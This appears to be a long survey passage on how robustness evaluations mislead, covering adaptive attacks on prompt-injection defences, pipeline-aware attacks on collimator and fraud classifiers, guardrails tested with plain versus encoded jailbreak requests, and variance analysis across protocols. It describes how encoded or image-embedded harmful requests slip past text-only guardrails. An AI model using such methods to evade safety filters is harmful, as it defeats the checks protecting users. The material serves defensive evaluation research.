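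Some operators may face only attackers who copy published attacks, and a fixed test is still useful to those operators. In *New prompt injection papers*, the developer and blogger Simon Willison, writing as simonw (2025), concludes from the retest that fixed attack strings are almost useless for evaluating these defences, and he doubts that reliable defences will arrive soon. Nasr and colleagues are less dismissive of detectors, which they consider useful against unsophisticated attackers. PIGuard's perfect result against the fixed template supports this view, though using it meant losing many tasks.

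The defences also did not all face the same test. Nasr and colleagues chose the attack they expected to work best on each defence and mostly kept the benchmark from that defence's original paper. They warn that the resulting attack success rates are not necessarily comparable, so RPO's 98% and MELON's 89% do not show that MELON is the stronger defence. The AgentDojo results are easier to compare because they all used the same attacker and budget, but the search ran only once per scenario, and its results vary a lot between runs.

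Unequal effort matters much less for showing that a defence can be broken. One verified success shows this however hard the attacker worked, while a failed search may only mean that the search was weak. On the 29 scenarios that people and the automated attacker both tried, the automated attacker succeeded in 69%, and at least one person succeeded in every one. This comparison favours people, because many of the scenarios were open to hundreds of them. Of the three people who tried all 29, one still did better than the automated attacker, succeeding in 75%, and the other two did worse.

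Different automated attackers also find different weaknesses. In Jain and colleagues' contests, the best single attacker found 24 distinct successful inputs against Gemini. All three together found 53, though across three times as many contests. A low success rate for one attacker is therefore weak evidence that a defence would withstand another.

Automatic judges also make mistakes, and a search that maximizes their scores will exploit those mistakes. Nasr and colleagues saw this in their test of StruQ, where the attacker found inputs that scored well but revealed nothing about the defence's robustness. They report checking all the attacks by hand. In the competition, human judges also reviewed disputed results.

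Checking reported successes by hand removes false ones but does not recover real successes that the judge missed, so the remaining errors can only make a defence look stronger than it is. Fixed rules also produce errors. Jain and colleagues report that their checks can miss a secret the defender reveals while refusing a request, and can count the defender as failing when it approves code it has already repaired. To estimate both kinds of error, an evaluator would have to review a random sample of failed attacks as well as the successful ones.

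## Attacks checked against the full deployed pipeline

Even an attack adapted to a classifier must get through the rest of the deployed pipeline, which may rescale an input before the model receives it, reject records that break a rule, or pass a text through several stages. Evaluators often leave these steps out because standard attack software is designed to run on a model alone. The reported robustness can then be too low or too high. Three studies from 2026 measured this error by comparing results from a simplified test with those from a test closer to real use.

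### Noise that the pipeline would remove

The Large Hadron Collider at CERN uses bent crystals to steer stray particles from the beam into an absorber. A crystal works only within a narrow range of angles, so operators rotate it slowly while two monitors, one near the crystal and one at the absorber, record the particles lost from the beam. A small neural network reads a sliding window of the two signals and classifies the alignment as good, partial or absent. In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) tested how much sensor noise this network tolerates. They searched for the worst possible noise with the same programs that security researchers use, although the collider has no attacker.

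Two steps precede the network. Normalisation subtracts a channel's mean over the window from every value and divides by the channel's standard deviation:

N(x) = (x − mean of x) / (standard deviation of x).

Padding then adds zeros on the left until the window has 630 time steps, because windows vary in length and the network needs a fixed input size.

Both steps restrict what the network can receive. A normalised channel always has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and its padding is always zero. An attack program that works directly on the network's input and raises every normalised value by 0.1 might change the network's answer, but no signal from the monitors could produce that input. If the monitors recorded a constant shift, normalisation would subtract it and the network would receive the same input as before. Fink and colleagues prove that such impossible inputs exist within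 any distance of a normalised window, however small.

To measure the effect on the robustness figure, they attacked simplified versions of the pipeline and then checked the results against the real one:

1. They ran the gradient attack PGD on 296 test windows. One simplified version kept using the original window's mean and standard deviation after the signal had changed. Another let the attack write into the padding.
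2. They recorded the robust accuracy that the attack software reported, which is the share of windows for which it found no successful change.
3. They converted each successful candidate back into a signal that the monitors could have recorded.
4. They rejected candidates that exceeded the noise limits or depended on altered padding.
5. They ran the remaining signals through the real normalisation, padding and network, and counted only those that still changed the predicted class.

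The table shows the results from ART, one of the two attack libraries they used.

| What the attack ignored | Robust accuracy reported by the software | Robust accuracy after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83.8% | 83.8% |
| Changes in the mean and standard deviation | 77.7% | 86.8% |
| The fixed padding | 71.6% | 91.9% |

Across both libraries, the network's measured robustness was 9 to 23 points lower under the simplified attacks than after the same candidates were checked against the full pipeline. Many candidates were impossible or stopped working once the real preprocessing was in place.

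The checked figures of 86.8% and 91.9% are also wrong, but they overstate the network's robustness. The attack that took the whole pipeline into account left a robust accuracy of 83.8%. An attack that can change the padding will make some of its changes there. Once the check removes them, the remaining changes may be too weak to fool the network, even when an attack confined to the real signal would have succeeded.

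Fink and colleagues therefore put the preprocessing inside the attack by adding normalisation and padding to the network as an extra first layer. This let the program calculate how a change in the raw signal would affect the final answer. Existing attack libraries can then run without modification. Even so, 83.8% is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. The other library, Foolbox, ran PGD with the same settings and found 79.4%, a difference of about 13 windows.

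The limits on the noise also affected robust accuracy. Both monitors respond to the same beam, so most real noise affects them together. Fink and colleagues therefore allowed a shared disturbance of up to 10% of each channel's standard deviation, plus up to 2% of separate noise per channel. They compared this with a simpler limit that let each channel vary independently by up to 12%. With the preprocessing handled correctly in both cases, robust accuracy was 79.4% under the first limit and 66.9% under the simpler one. Adding the check did not change the 66.9%. According to the paper, the check measured the padding and the total change per channel, so it would not have rejected noise that pushed the two channels in different directions.

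In operation, a person also looks at the network's output over many successive windows and would probably take a single wrong answer for a glitch. Neighbouring windows share most of their data, so they cannot be attacked separately, because the noise at a given moment must have the same value in every window that contains it. Fink and colleagues searched for a single disturbance that would fool a run of windows, and on one recorded scan they changed the output from "good alignment" to "partial alignment" throughout the targeted stretch. One scan gives no failure rate, but it shows that requiring consistency over time does not rule out such failures.

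### Loan records that cannot exist

Financial records obey rules too. For a loan with amount A, monthly interest rate r and a term of t months, the monthly instalment must be

A × r(1 + r)^t / ((1 + r)^t − 1).

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332. If an attack program lowers the instalment to $320 and changes nothing else, a lender's software could reject the record before any model scored it. Under other rules, a borrower cannot have more open accounts than total accounts, and a card cannot be partly Visa and partly Mastercard. Zaro found that most network flows also broke simple arithmetic rules after alteration.

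Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, tested fraud and credit-risk models under four protocols with the same data, model and limit on changes.

- Protocol A lets the attack change any field and counts every result.
- Protocol B takes the altered records from Protocol A and discards those that break a rule.
- Protocol C1 repairs the record after every step of the attack. On loan data, for example, it recalculates the instalment from the current amount, rate and term.
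- Protocol C2 makes the same repairs and also freezes the fields that an attacker could not influence. A borrower can ask for a different amount or misstate an income, but cannot edit a credit bureau's files.

The experiments used four datasets: CCFD (card payments), IEEE-CIS (online payments), LCLD (loans from Lending Club, where the model predicts default) and Sparkov (simulated card payments). The fields in CCFD are anonymised, so there are no meaningful rules to enforce, and Protocols A and B therefore give the same result on that dataset.

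The main measure is PR-AUC, the area under the curve that plots precision against the share of fraud caught. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that ranks records at random scores about the share of fraud in the data, which is 0.20 for LCLD and below 0.04 for the other datasets. The table shows a small neural network's scores under a gradient attack.

| Dataset | No attack | A: any change | B: invalid records discarded | C1: repaired during the attack | C2: repaired, some fields frozen |
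|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCFD | 0.683 | 0.598 | 0.598 | – | – |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.433 | 0.075 | 0.433 | 0.079 | 0.412 |
| LCLD | 0.308 | 0.105 | 0.306 | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Sparkov | 0.626 | 0.005 | 0.626 | 0.440 | 0.501 |

On Sparkov and IEEE-CIS, Protocol A makes the model look almost useless, but the attack does much less damage under C2, which limits the attacker to valid records and accessible fields. On LCLD, Protocol B is misleading because the attack appears to have practically no effect, while under C2 the model's score falls to 0.105, about half that of random ranking.

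Zeng and colleagues also counted the altered records that changed the model's prediction and obeyed all the rules. The counts are averages over three runs.

| Dataset | A and B | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| LCLD | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

Freezing fields increased the count on LCLD, although the published rates imply that the attack changed about 2,830 predictions under both C1 and C2. Under C1, 27% of those records still broke some rule, because the repair covered only the instalment. Freezing fields such as the number of open accounts presumably stopped the attack from breaking the remaining rules. The attack could still change almost as many predictions, since the model relies heavily on fields that borrowers fill in themselves. On IEEE-CIS, freezing fields removed most of the successes, which suggests that the useful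 information there is in fields the attacker cannot change.

### Why discarding invalid records is not enough

In the $10,000 loan example, suppose the model approves any application with an instalment of $320 or less. The unconstrained attack gets approval with the smallest change, lowering only the instalment. Protocol B discards the resulting record as invalid and counts a failure. But the borrower could have asked for about $9,630, a valid application for which the formula gives an instalment of $320. Protocol B never tests this application because the attack stopped once it had found the invalid record.

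In symbols, let S(x) be the set of altered records within the attacker's limits and V the set of valid records. Protocol B asks whether the one record that the attack happened to pick from S(x) lies in V. Protocol C asks whether any record in both S(x) and V fools the model. If the searches are thorough, then

successes under B ≤ successes among valid records ≤ successes under A.

Protocol B therefore gives a lower bound on what the attacker can do, and Protocol A gives an upper bound. When the two are close, an evaluator can skip the more elaborate attack. On LCLD they are far apart, because only about one in a thousand of the changed predictions under Protocol A came from a valid record. In the collimator results, the attack that handled the preprocessing correctly likewise falls between the unchecked and checked results of the simplified attacks.

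Under Protocol B, no altered record was valid on IEEE-CIS or Sparkov, so there were no attacked records to score. The published scores, 0.433 and 0.626, match the scores without an attack to three decimal places, evidently because the calculation fell back on the unaltered records. They therefore measure ordinary performance rather than robustness.

This also helps explain why the best model on LCLD changed. Gradient attacks do not work on XGBoost's decision trees, so Zeng and colleagues compared model types with Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help the attack. The ensemble averages the predictions of XGBoost, the neural network and a logistic regression.

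| Model on LCLD | PR-AUC under A | PR-AUC under B |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.179 | 0.360 |
| Ensemble | 0.139 | 0.367 |
| Neural network | 0.121 | 0.305 |

XGBoost scores highest under Protocol A, and the ensemble scores highest under Protocol B, by 0.007. The neural network's score under B is within 0.003 of its score without an attack, as it is on the other two datasets with rules. The paper does not give XGBoost's or the ensemble's scores without an attack, but if the same holds for them, the ensemble scores higher under B because it predicts defaults slightly better on ordinary data, and a lender who chose it for its robustness would have misread the result. Under C2, with the gradient attack, the ensemble scores only 0.108. XGBoost has no valid result under Protocol C, so the study does not show which of the two is harder for a constrained attacker to fool.

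Protocol C can also rule out changes that a real attacker could make. Each processed field could change by at most 0.1. A category such as the type of card is stored as a 1 for the actual type and a 0 for each of the others. The attack can lower the 1 only to 0.9 and raise a 0 only to 0.1, so the repair rounds the record back to the original category. The attack could therefore never switch categories, although a real fraudster can buy a different kind of product or use a different card. The low counts for IEEE-CIS and Sparkov may partly reflect this. Zeng and colleagues describe the limit as a stress test and suggest replacing it with one based on what each change would cost the attacker.

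The counts can also overstate the risk of fraud, because the paper counts any changed prediction as a success, including one that makes a reliable borrower look risky. No applicant would want that change, so an evaluator interested in fraud should count only changes from "risky" to "safe".

### A defence that read the plain request

*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) varied what the defence could read, whereas the collimator and loan studies varied what the attacker could do. (*The Model's Tell*, whose first author is also called Zhang, is a separate study.) It tested guardrails, which are safeguards placed around a language model, against harmful requests that an attacker had encoded to disguise their meaning. A deployed guardrail receives the encoded text, but a benchmark stores the plain request next to it, so an evaluator can pass the plain version to the guardrail without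 noticing.

The three percentages in the title are the guardrail's share of all refusals, not attack success rates. A protected system can refuse because the guardrail blocked the prompt or because the model behind it declined to answer, and most papers report only the total. These two kinds of refusal are easy to separate because a guardrail that blocks a prompt returns a fixed message instead of the model's answer. If the guardrail blocks 28 of 100 prompts and the model refuses 34 of the rest, the guardrail's share is 28/62, or 45%.

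Zhang and colleagues calculated this share for WildGuard, a text classifier, in front of two models that accept both text and images.

| What WildGuard received | Prompts blocked by WildGuard, of 100 | Further refusals by the model | WildGuard's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A placeholder, with the request in an image | 0 | All refusals | 0% |
| The encoded text that the attacker sent | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% |
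| The plain request behind the encoded text | 98 | About 1 | 99% |

An attacker can create the first two situations, but only an evaluator can create the third. If a deployed guardrail had the plain request, the encoding would already have failed to hide it.

WildGuard's 0% reflects the fact that it accepts only text, so it never received the images. It also passed all 200 harmless requests that the researchers presented as images. Whether this matters depends on the model behind the guardrail. With Pixtral-12B, attacks that put harmful requests in images succeeded 60% of the time with no guardrail and about as often with either of two text-only guardrails. A guardrail that reads images reduced this to 2%. A text-only test would have missed this difference because it leaves out the images that the deployed system accepts.

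Zhang and colleagues ran three kinds of defence both ways to measure how much the plain request inflates a defence's apparent benefit. WildGuard either blocks a prompt or lets it through. ECSO prompts the model to judge whether its first answer is harmful and, if so, has it describe the attached image and answer again without it. SemanticSmooth rewrites the prompt several times and chooses among the answers by majority vote. The table gives average attack success rates over two models and two encodings, calculated from the published results.

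| Defence | No defence | Defence given the plain request | Defence given what the attacker sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 51.8% | 1.0% | 37.0% |
| ECSO | 49.0% | 25.5% | 47.5% |
| SemanticSmooth | 51.8% | 22.0% | 20.3% |

WildGuard seemed to reduce attack success by about 51 points, but the reduction was only 15 points after the correction. Across the four combinations, its benefit fell from 38–59 points to 9–20, and three of the four corrected benefits were statistically significant. ECSO's benefit was 8–38 points before the correction and was not statistically significant in any combination afterward. Its largest benefit on a commercial model fell from 63 points to 3. SemanticSmooth performed about equally well with and without the correction.

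The corrected WildGuard results also show that the share of prompts blocked can overstate the protection a classifier adds. WildGuard blocked 28 to 30% of prompts, but attack success fell by only 9 to 20 percentage points, presumably because the model would have refused some of the blocked prompts anyway.

Zhang and colleagues expected ECSO to gain most from the plain request when judging whether the first answer was harmful. They tested this by supplying the plain request to one stage at a time. Supplying it to the judging stage made no significant difference. Where the overall effect was large, most of it came from the final stage, in which the model writes a new answer. There, the model readily refused the plain request because its harmful content was no longer disguised, so the test had replaced the attack with an easier one. SemanticSmooth avoided this problem because it writes all its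 answers from the encoded text and uses the plain request only to choose among them. The researchers isolated the stages only in ECSO, so this explanation is less certain for the other two defences.

Even a careful evaluator can make this mistake, because ECSO's published code has a single field for the prompt and doesn't distinguish what the attacker sent from what the benchmark has on file. Zhang and colleagues read the code of four other projects and one widely used benchmark, and found several in which the two texts could easily be confused. They found no other published result that the confusion had inflated, so they call it a hazard rather than a widespread error.

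The corrected figures still come from fixed attacks on two open models, and an attacker who adapted to a defence could succeed more often. A defence can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing nearly everything. In a wider comparison, the configuration with the best safety results on Google's Gemini models refused 74% to 100% of harmless prompts.

### What each side should have in the test

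If a test lets the attacker do something a real attacker could not, such as write into padding or invent an impossible loan, the classifier looks less robust than it is. An evaluator can detect this by feeding every successful attack into the pipeline at the point where a real attacker's input would enter, and can then exclude the attacks that fail there.

A classifier looks more robust than it is if the test wrongly restricts the attacker. Discarding invalid successes does this, because the attacker gets no chance to look for valid ones. When the replay removes many successes, the evaluator should build the preprocessing and the rules into the attack and run it again. The evaluator should also list the fields and channels a real attacker controls, including images and categories, and confirm that the attack could use each of them.

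If a test gives the defence text that the deployed system could not have obtained from the attacker's input, the defence looks more effective than it is. To find such text, the evaluator can log the exact input to every stage of the defence and compare it with what the attacker sent. The evaluator then has to remove the text and rerun the attack.

These errors can offset one another, so a test that makes them can still produce a plausible result. In their crudest test, Fink and colleagues ignored the normalisation and padding and used the simpler noise limit. The attack software reported a robust accuracy of 9.5%, which rose to 76.7% when the attack was checked against the full pipeline. The correct attack gave 79.4%, less than three points higher, even though the crude attack was allowed unrealistic noise and wasted effort on changes that the pipeline would remove.

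## Whether the protocol or the model moves the figure more

In many of the studies above, changing the protocol substantially changed the same classifier's robustness figure. But different classifiers also get different figures under a single protocol. To find out whether the protocol or the model has the larger effect, an evaluator has to test several models under the same set of protocols.

The protocol effect is the change in one model's figure between two protocols, and the model effect is the difference between models under one protocol. The interaction is how much the protocol effect varies from model to model. For example, going from cross-validation to LODO lowers the AUC of Fomin's probe by 8.4 points on Llama-3.1-8B and by 16.9 points on Qwen-3.5-2B, so the interaction for these two models is 8.5 points.

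If a protocol lowers every model's figure by the same amount, the ranking and the gaps between models stay the same. Someone who only has to choose a model can ignore that drop, but it matters to an operator who needs to know how many attacks will get through. An interaction, where the size of the drop depends on the model, matters to both because it can change which model looks best.

### Eight AUCs divided three ways

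Fomin reports AUCs for four language models under two protocols. The breakdown of their variation below is not from the paper. It uses only those eight published values, written as points out of 100.

The probes' average AUC is 99.78 under cross-validation and 87.65 under LODO, a drop of 12.1 points. The overall average is 93.71, which is 6.0625 points from each protocol's average. Averaged over both protocols, the probes score 95.40 on Llama (1.69 points above the overall average), 95.95 on Gemma-3-27B (2.24 above), 92.15 on Qwen-3.5-4B (1.56 below) and 91.35 on Qwen-3.5-2B (2.36 below). The total variation is 358.1, the sum of the squared distances of all eight AUCs from the overall average.

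| Source of variation | Calculation | Sum of squares | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | 8 × 6.0625² | 294.0 | 82% |
| Model | 2 × (1.69² + 2.24² + 1.56² + 2.36²) | 31.8 | 9% |
| Interaction | 358.1 − 294.0 − 31.8 | 32.3 | 9% |

The multipliers count how many AUCs share each distance: all eight for the protocol and two for each model.

Squaring the differences makes the protocol's lead over the model's look larger than it is in points. The average drop is 12.1 points, while the best and worst models differ by 9.1 points under LODO and only 0.3 under cross-validation. The model and interaction shares are almost equal because this calculation splits model differences evenly between the two shares when models differ under only one of two protocols.

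The shares also depend on which models and protocols are in the table. Without the two Qwen models, the protocol's share rises to 99%, because Llama and Gemma score within a point of each other under both protocols. With a different pair of protocols, the model's share can be the larger one. Holding out whole categories of attack lowered the pooled AUC to 2.8 points below its LODO level. If all four probes lost the same 2.8 points, the protocol would account for 11% of the variation between LODO and that stricter test, and the model for 89%.

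"Model" can also mean the type of classifier. On Llama under LODO, logistic regression on the raw activations had an AUC of 0.912, a small neural network 0.841 and a regression on sparse-autoencoder features 0.838. That 7.4-point range is nearly as large as the 8.4-point drop in AUC that the change of protocol caused for logistic regression on the raw activations.

### Fixed protocols under which models differ widely

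Two results from earlier sections show how much the model can matter. On tau-bench, the fifteen released detectors in *Passing the Test You Trained On* catch between 2.9% and 100% of injections at a 1% false positive rate. Among Zaro's intrusion detectors, the random forest catches 36 percentage points more of the unseen attack families than XGBoost.

The table shows the result of the same division for those studies, again calculated from published figures. The intrusion detectors are the random forest, XGBoost and the 1D-CNN, the three that Zaro tested under both the random and the time split.

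| Models | Protocols compared | Protocol | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 prompt-attack probes | Cross-validation and LODO | 82% | 9% | 9% |
| 3 intrusion detectors | Known attacks and unseen families | 75% | 12% | 12% |
| 3 intrusion detectors | Random and time split, both on unseen families | 2% | 98% | Under 1% |
| 15 injection detectors | AgentDojo, tau-bench and BIPIA | 10% | 44% | 47% |

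For the same three intrusion detectors, leaving out an attack family lowers the average score by over 50 points, and the protocol accounts for 75% of the variation in scores. Switching from a random to a time split lowers the average by about 6 points, and the protocol accounts for 2% of the variation.

The choice of benchmark matters for the injection detectors, even though the benchmark's own share is only 10%. The largest share is the interaction, which means that detectors gain or lose very different amounts when the benchmark changes. PIGuard, which does far better on BIPIA than on the other two benchmarks, accounts for about 30% of the interaction. The interaction share also includes noise, because there is only one figure for each detector on each benchmark.

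The 36-point difference between the two tree ensembles also depends on the protocol. It shrinks to 15 points when the average weights families by their number of flows, and to 12 on the 2018 dataset. Zaro retrained both ensembles to classify traffic by attack family instead of only separating attacks from benign traffic. The random forest's average then fell from 76.2% to 67.0% and XGBoost's rose from 40.2% to 52.7%, leaving a difference of 14 points. XGBoost's gain came almost entirely from botnet flows.

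Safety tests of language models provide another counterexample. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, scored models in Norwegian using two further language models, an auditor that plays the user and a judge that grades the conversation. The auditor and judge belong to the protocol. For each of the three roles, the researchers calculated partial eta squared:

variation due to the role / (variation due to the role + unexplained variation).

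The value was 0.52 for the tested model (95% interval 0.41 to 0.62), 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These values have different denominators, so they need not add up to 1. Some of the tested models had been altered to remove their tendency to refuse, which would be expected to increase the differences between models. However, the results were similar when the researchers analysed the altered and unaltered models separately.

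Dividing each value by 1 minus itself expresses it as a multiple of the unexplained variation. On this scale, the tested model accounts for about 1.1 times the unexplained variation, and the auditor and judge together account for about 0.7 times. When Gautam and colleagues added a stronger commercial model as auditor and judge, the three values changed to 0.46, 0.39 and 0.18. The tested model then accounted for roughly 0.85 times the unexplained variation, about the same as the auditor and judge together.

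Gautam and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement between judges is about the overall level of the scores and cancels out when two models are compared under the same judge, but they do not measure how much cancels. Changing the auditor did change the differences between models.

A second analysis attributes far more of the variation to the judge. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 43.8% of the variation in ratings on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, to the choice of judge, and 73% to all terms that involve the judge. However, it treats each prompt and its answer as a single item, so it does not separately measure the variation due to differences between the models that wrote the answers. Its 73% therefore cannot be compared with the model's share in the other studies.

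### Why easy tests make models look alike

A figure near its maximum leaves little room for models to differ. Suppose a detector's scores for attacks and for benign inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres are d standard deviations apart. The AUC is then

AUC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Take one detector with d = 3.5 and a better one with d = 4. Their AUCs are 0.993 and 0.998, a difference of 0.4 points. If a harder test reduces both separations by 2, the AUCs become 0.856 and 0.921, a difference of 6.6 points. The better detector's lead in separation is half a standard deviation in both tests.

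This compression depends on whether the difference is measured in points or as a ratio. Under cross-validation, Fomin's Llama probe ranks 0.4% of attack and benign pairs the wrong way round and the Gemma probe 0.1%, a ratio of four, though rounding makes that ratio uncertain. Under LODO, the worst and best probes get 17.1% and 8.0% of pairs wrong, a ratio of about two. The models therefore differ more in relative terms under cross-validation, the easier test. When the variation is measured in the logarithm of the odds, AUC / (1 − AUC), the protocol accounts for 96% of it and the model and the interaction for about 2% each. Points are the better scale for an operator who wants to know how many more errors to expect.

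Compression shrinks the gaps between models but cannot change their order, yet the Llama probe ranks last of the four under cross-validation and second under LODO. If the tiny differences under cross-validation are real, LODO must also measure something that cross-validation does not. Some of the differences under LODO, such as the gap between the Llama and Qwen-3.5-2B probes on InjecAgent, are also much too large for compression to explain.

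Small differences between detection rates near 100% are also hard to measure. Suppose two detectors catch 99.9% and 99.6% of 1,000 attacks, so they miss one and four. If all five misses are on different attacks, two equally good detectors would split them at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time, so the result gives a developer little reason to prefer the detector with 99.9%.

### A stronger attack on 326 image classifiers

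A test can also be so hard that nearly every model scores close to zero. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers using two gradient attacks, FGSM and PGD. Its robustness score is the share of a model's ordinary accuracy that remains under attack, averaged over the two attacks. The paper then repeated the comparison with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks that includes two versions of PGD and a gradient-free search.

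Under AutoAttack, the mean score fell from 0.20 to 0.04 and the standard deviation from 0.11 to 0.03. The model rankings under the two protocols had a correlation of 0.64, where 1 would mean the same order. Based on these means and standard deviations, about half of the variation in scores comes from the protocol, and the other half comes from the model and its interaction with the protocol.

The averages for models grouped by training method show what changed. The groups contain different architectures, so only large differences between them are informative.

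| Training | FGSM and PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (19 models) | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| A1, a recipe with 600 passes through the data (19 models) | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| On attacked images (11 models) | 0.52 | 0.68 |

The A1 recipe seems to give almost as much robustness as training on attacked images when tested with FGSM and PGD, but practically none when tested with AutoAttack. A developer who relied on the weaker tests could have chosen A1 because training on attacked images lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

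A stronger attack cannot leave a model with a higher score if the limits on changes to the image are the same, so the rise from 0.52 to 0.68 shows that AutoAttack was not simply a stronger version of the first test. The first test may have permitted larger changes, because the formula given for PGD allows a change of 8/255 at each of ten steps and does not cap the total.

Hesse and colleagues prefer their own test for a broad comparison because AutoAttack lowers the scores of almost all models not trained on attacked images to below 0.1. They also report that nearly all their conclusions about training methods and architectures hold under both tests. Their preference is reasonable for ranking ordinary models, since scores between 0.03 and 0.05 hardly separate them. But the low scores are the useful result for an operator who expects a capable attacker.

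### Telling a protocol effect from noise

Before attributing a change to the protocol, an evaluator should check that it exceeds the change that chance alone would produce. As with two versions of a detector, small changes are easier to detect on the same items. Cross-validation and LODO each score every prompt once, so an evaluator can compare their verdicts prompt by prompt. Let n be the number of prompts, b the number classified correctly only under cross-validation, and c the number classified correctly only under LODO. The drop in accuracy and its approximate standard error are

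drop = (b − c) / n,

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)² / n) / n.

With 1,000 prompts, b = 90 and c = 10, the drop is 8 points, with a 95% margin of about ±1.9 points. Prompts on which the two verdicts agree do not contribute to the drop.

This margin covers only the choice of prompts. Fomin gives the Llama probe's LODO AUC of 0.912 a 95% interval from 0.911 to 0.915, which is narrow because the test has 105,034 prompts. But those prompts come from only 17 datasets, and a customer's traffic would in effect be an eighteenth, so an interval over datasets is more relevant to that customer. For the six datasets with official test sets, the mean accuracy gap is 14 points, with a 95% interval from about 4 to 24. The drop is very probably real, but its size for the next dataset is uncertain.

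The effect of the model varies widely across the six unseen attack families. The random forest's detection rate minus XGBoost's is 0, 1, 38, 50, 53 and 73 points. The mean difference is 36 points, with an interval from about 5 to 67 if the families are treated as a sample of possible attacks. This interval is only a rough guide, because the sample is small and was not drawn at random.

Random seeds capture a different source of noise, the random variation in sampling and training. Zaro used five seeds, and more seeds would not show how the detectors do on a seventh family. Five seeds are also few for a test that uses only the direction of the change. Even if all five show a drop, chance alone would make five seeds change in the same direction, up or down, 1 time in 16, or 6.25%. Six seeds would lower this to about 3%.

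Running the same models again with different seeds does not add models to the sample. Zaro scores four detectors, with five seeds each, on robustness to altered attacks and detection of unseen families, which gives 20 pairs of scores. Treating the pairs as independent would give a p-value below 0.001 for the correlation between the two scores, but a test on the four detectors' averages gives 0.21. Four detectors can be ranked in only 24 ways, so even perfect agreement between the two rankings would give a p-value of 0.04.

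An evaluator can also overestimate the precision of repeated runs. Gautam and colleagues report that a single run of a safe model differs from its ten-run average by a mean of 8.3 points, and that a nine-run average differs from it by 0.9. They conclude that ten runs are stable to within about a point, but the two averages share nine runs. Leaving one run out moves the average by one ninth of that run's distance from the full average, which accounts for the 0.9-point difference (8.3 / 9). If the runs are roughly normally distributed, the standard error of a ten-run average is about 3 points. Some of the 5- to 20-point differences they use to compare models may therefore be within the noise.

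To separate the interaction between model and protocol from noise, the evaluator has to repeat the test for every combination of the two. *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, repeats each scenario, so it can estimate the variation due to the model, the scenario, their interaction and the individual trial. The variation between trials exceeded the variation between scenarios on all nine of its metrics, and a single run per scenario would have mixed these two sources of variation.

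### How common undisclosed faults are

Readers usually have to compare figures from different papers, each of which tests its own model under its own protocol. If one paper reported the Qwen-3.5-2B probe's AUC under cross-validation (0.998) and another reported the Gemma probe's AUC under LODO (0.920), the Qwen probe would seem better by 7.8 points, although the Gemma probe scores higher under both protocols.

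Surveys suggest that such differences often go unmentioned. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (USENIX Security 2022) reviewed 30 papers from the previous decade for ten common pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. The pitfalls include sampling bias, where the data do not represent the real problem; data snooping, where training uses information that would not be available in practice; and biased parameter selection, where the developer tunes settings on the test data. Fomin's comparison of language models has a mild form of the last of these because it picks each model's layer by LODO accuracy, which probably makes the drop from cross-validation look slightly smaller than it is.

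*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, NDSS security conference, 2026) similarly reviewed 72 papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine pitfalls. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls found in them. The table gives the results for four of the nine.

| Pitfall | Clearly present throughout | Also counting partly or likely present |
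|---|---|---|
| Model not identified precisely | 74% | 86% |
| Test data may be in the training data | 21% | 65% |
| Findings extended to untested models | 19% | 47% |
| Classifier may rely on unrelated features | 6% | 31% |

For data leakage, the count depends heavily on the "likely" cases where, for example, a public test set is older than the model's training data. The survey also covers far more than detectors, including papers on finding and repairing software flaws. Comparing it with the earlier survey cannot show a trend, because the two use different lists of pitfalls and cover different kinds of papers.

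Evertz and colleagues measured the effect of some pitfalls, because readers cannot tell from the presence of a pitfall alone whether a figure is wrong, or by how much. When they added 20% of the test items to the training data of a model that detects software flaws, its F1 rose by 0.08 to 0.11.

The developers of a published hate-speech detector said only that it used GPT-4. When it was rerun with the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it caught 82% of hateful posts, and with a version from January 2024 it caught 41%. Anyone comparing two papers that both named "GPT-4" could easily blame the protocol for a difference that came from the model.
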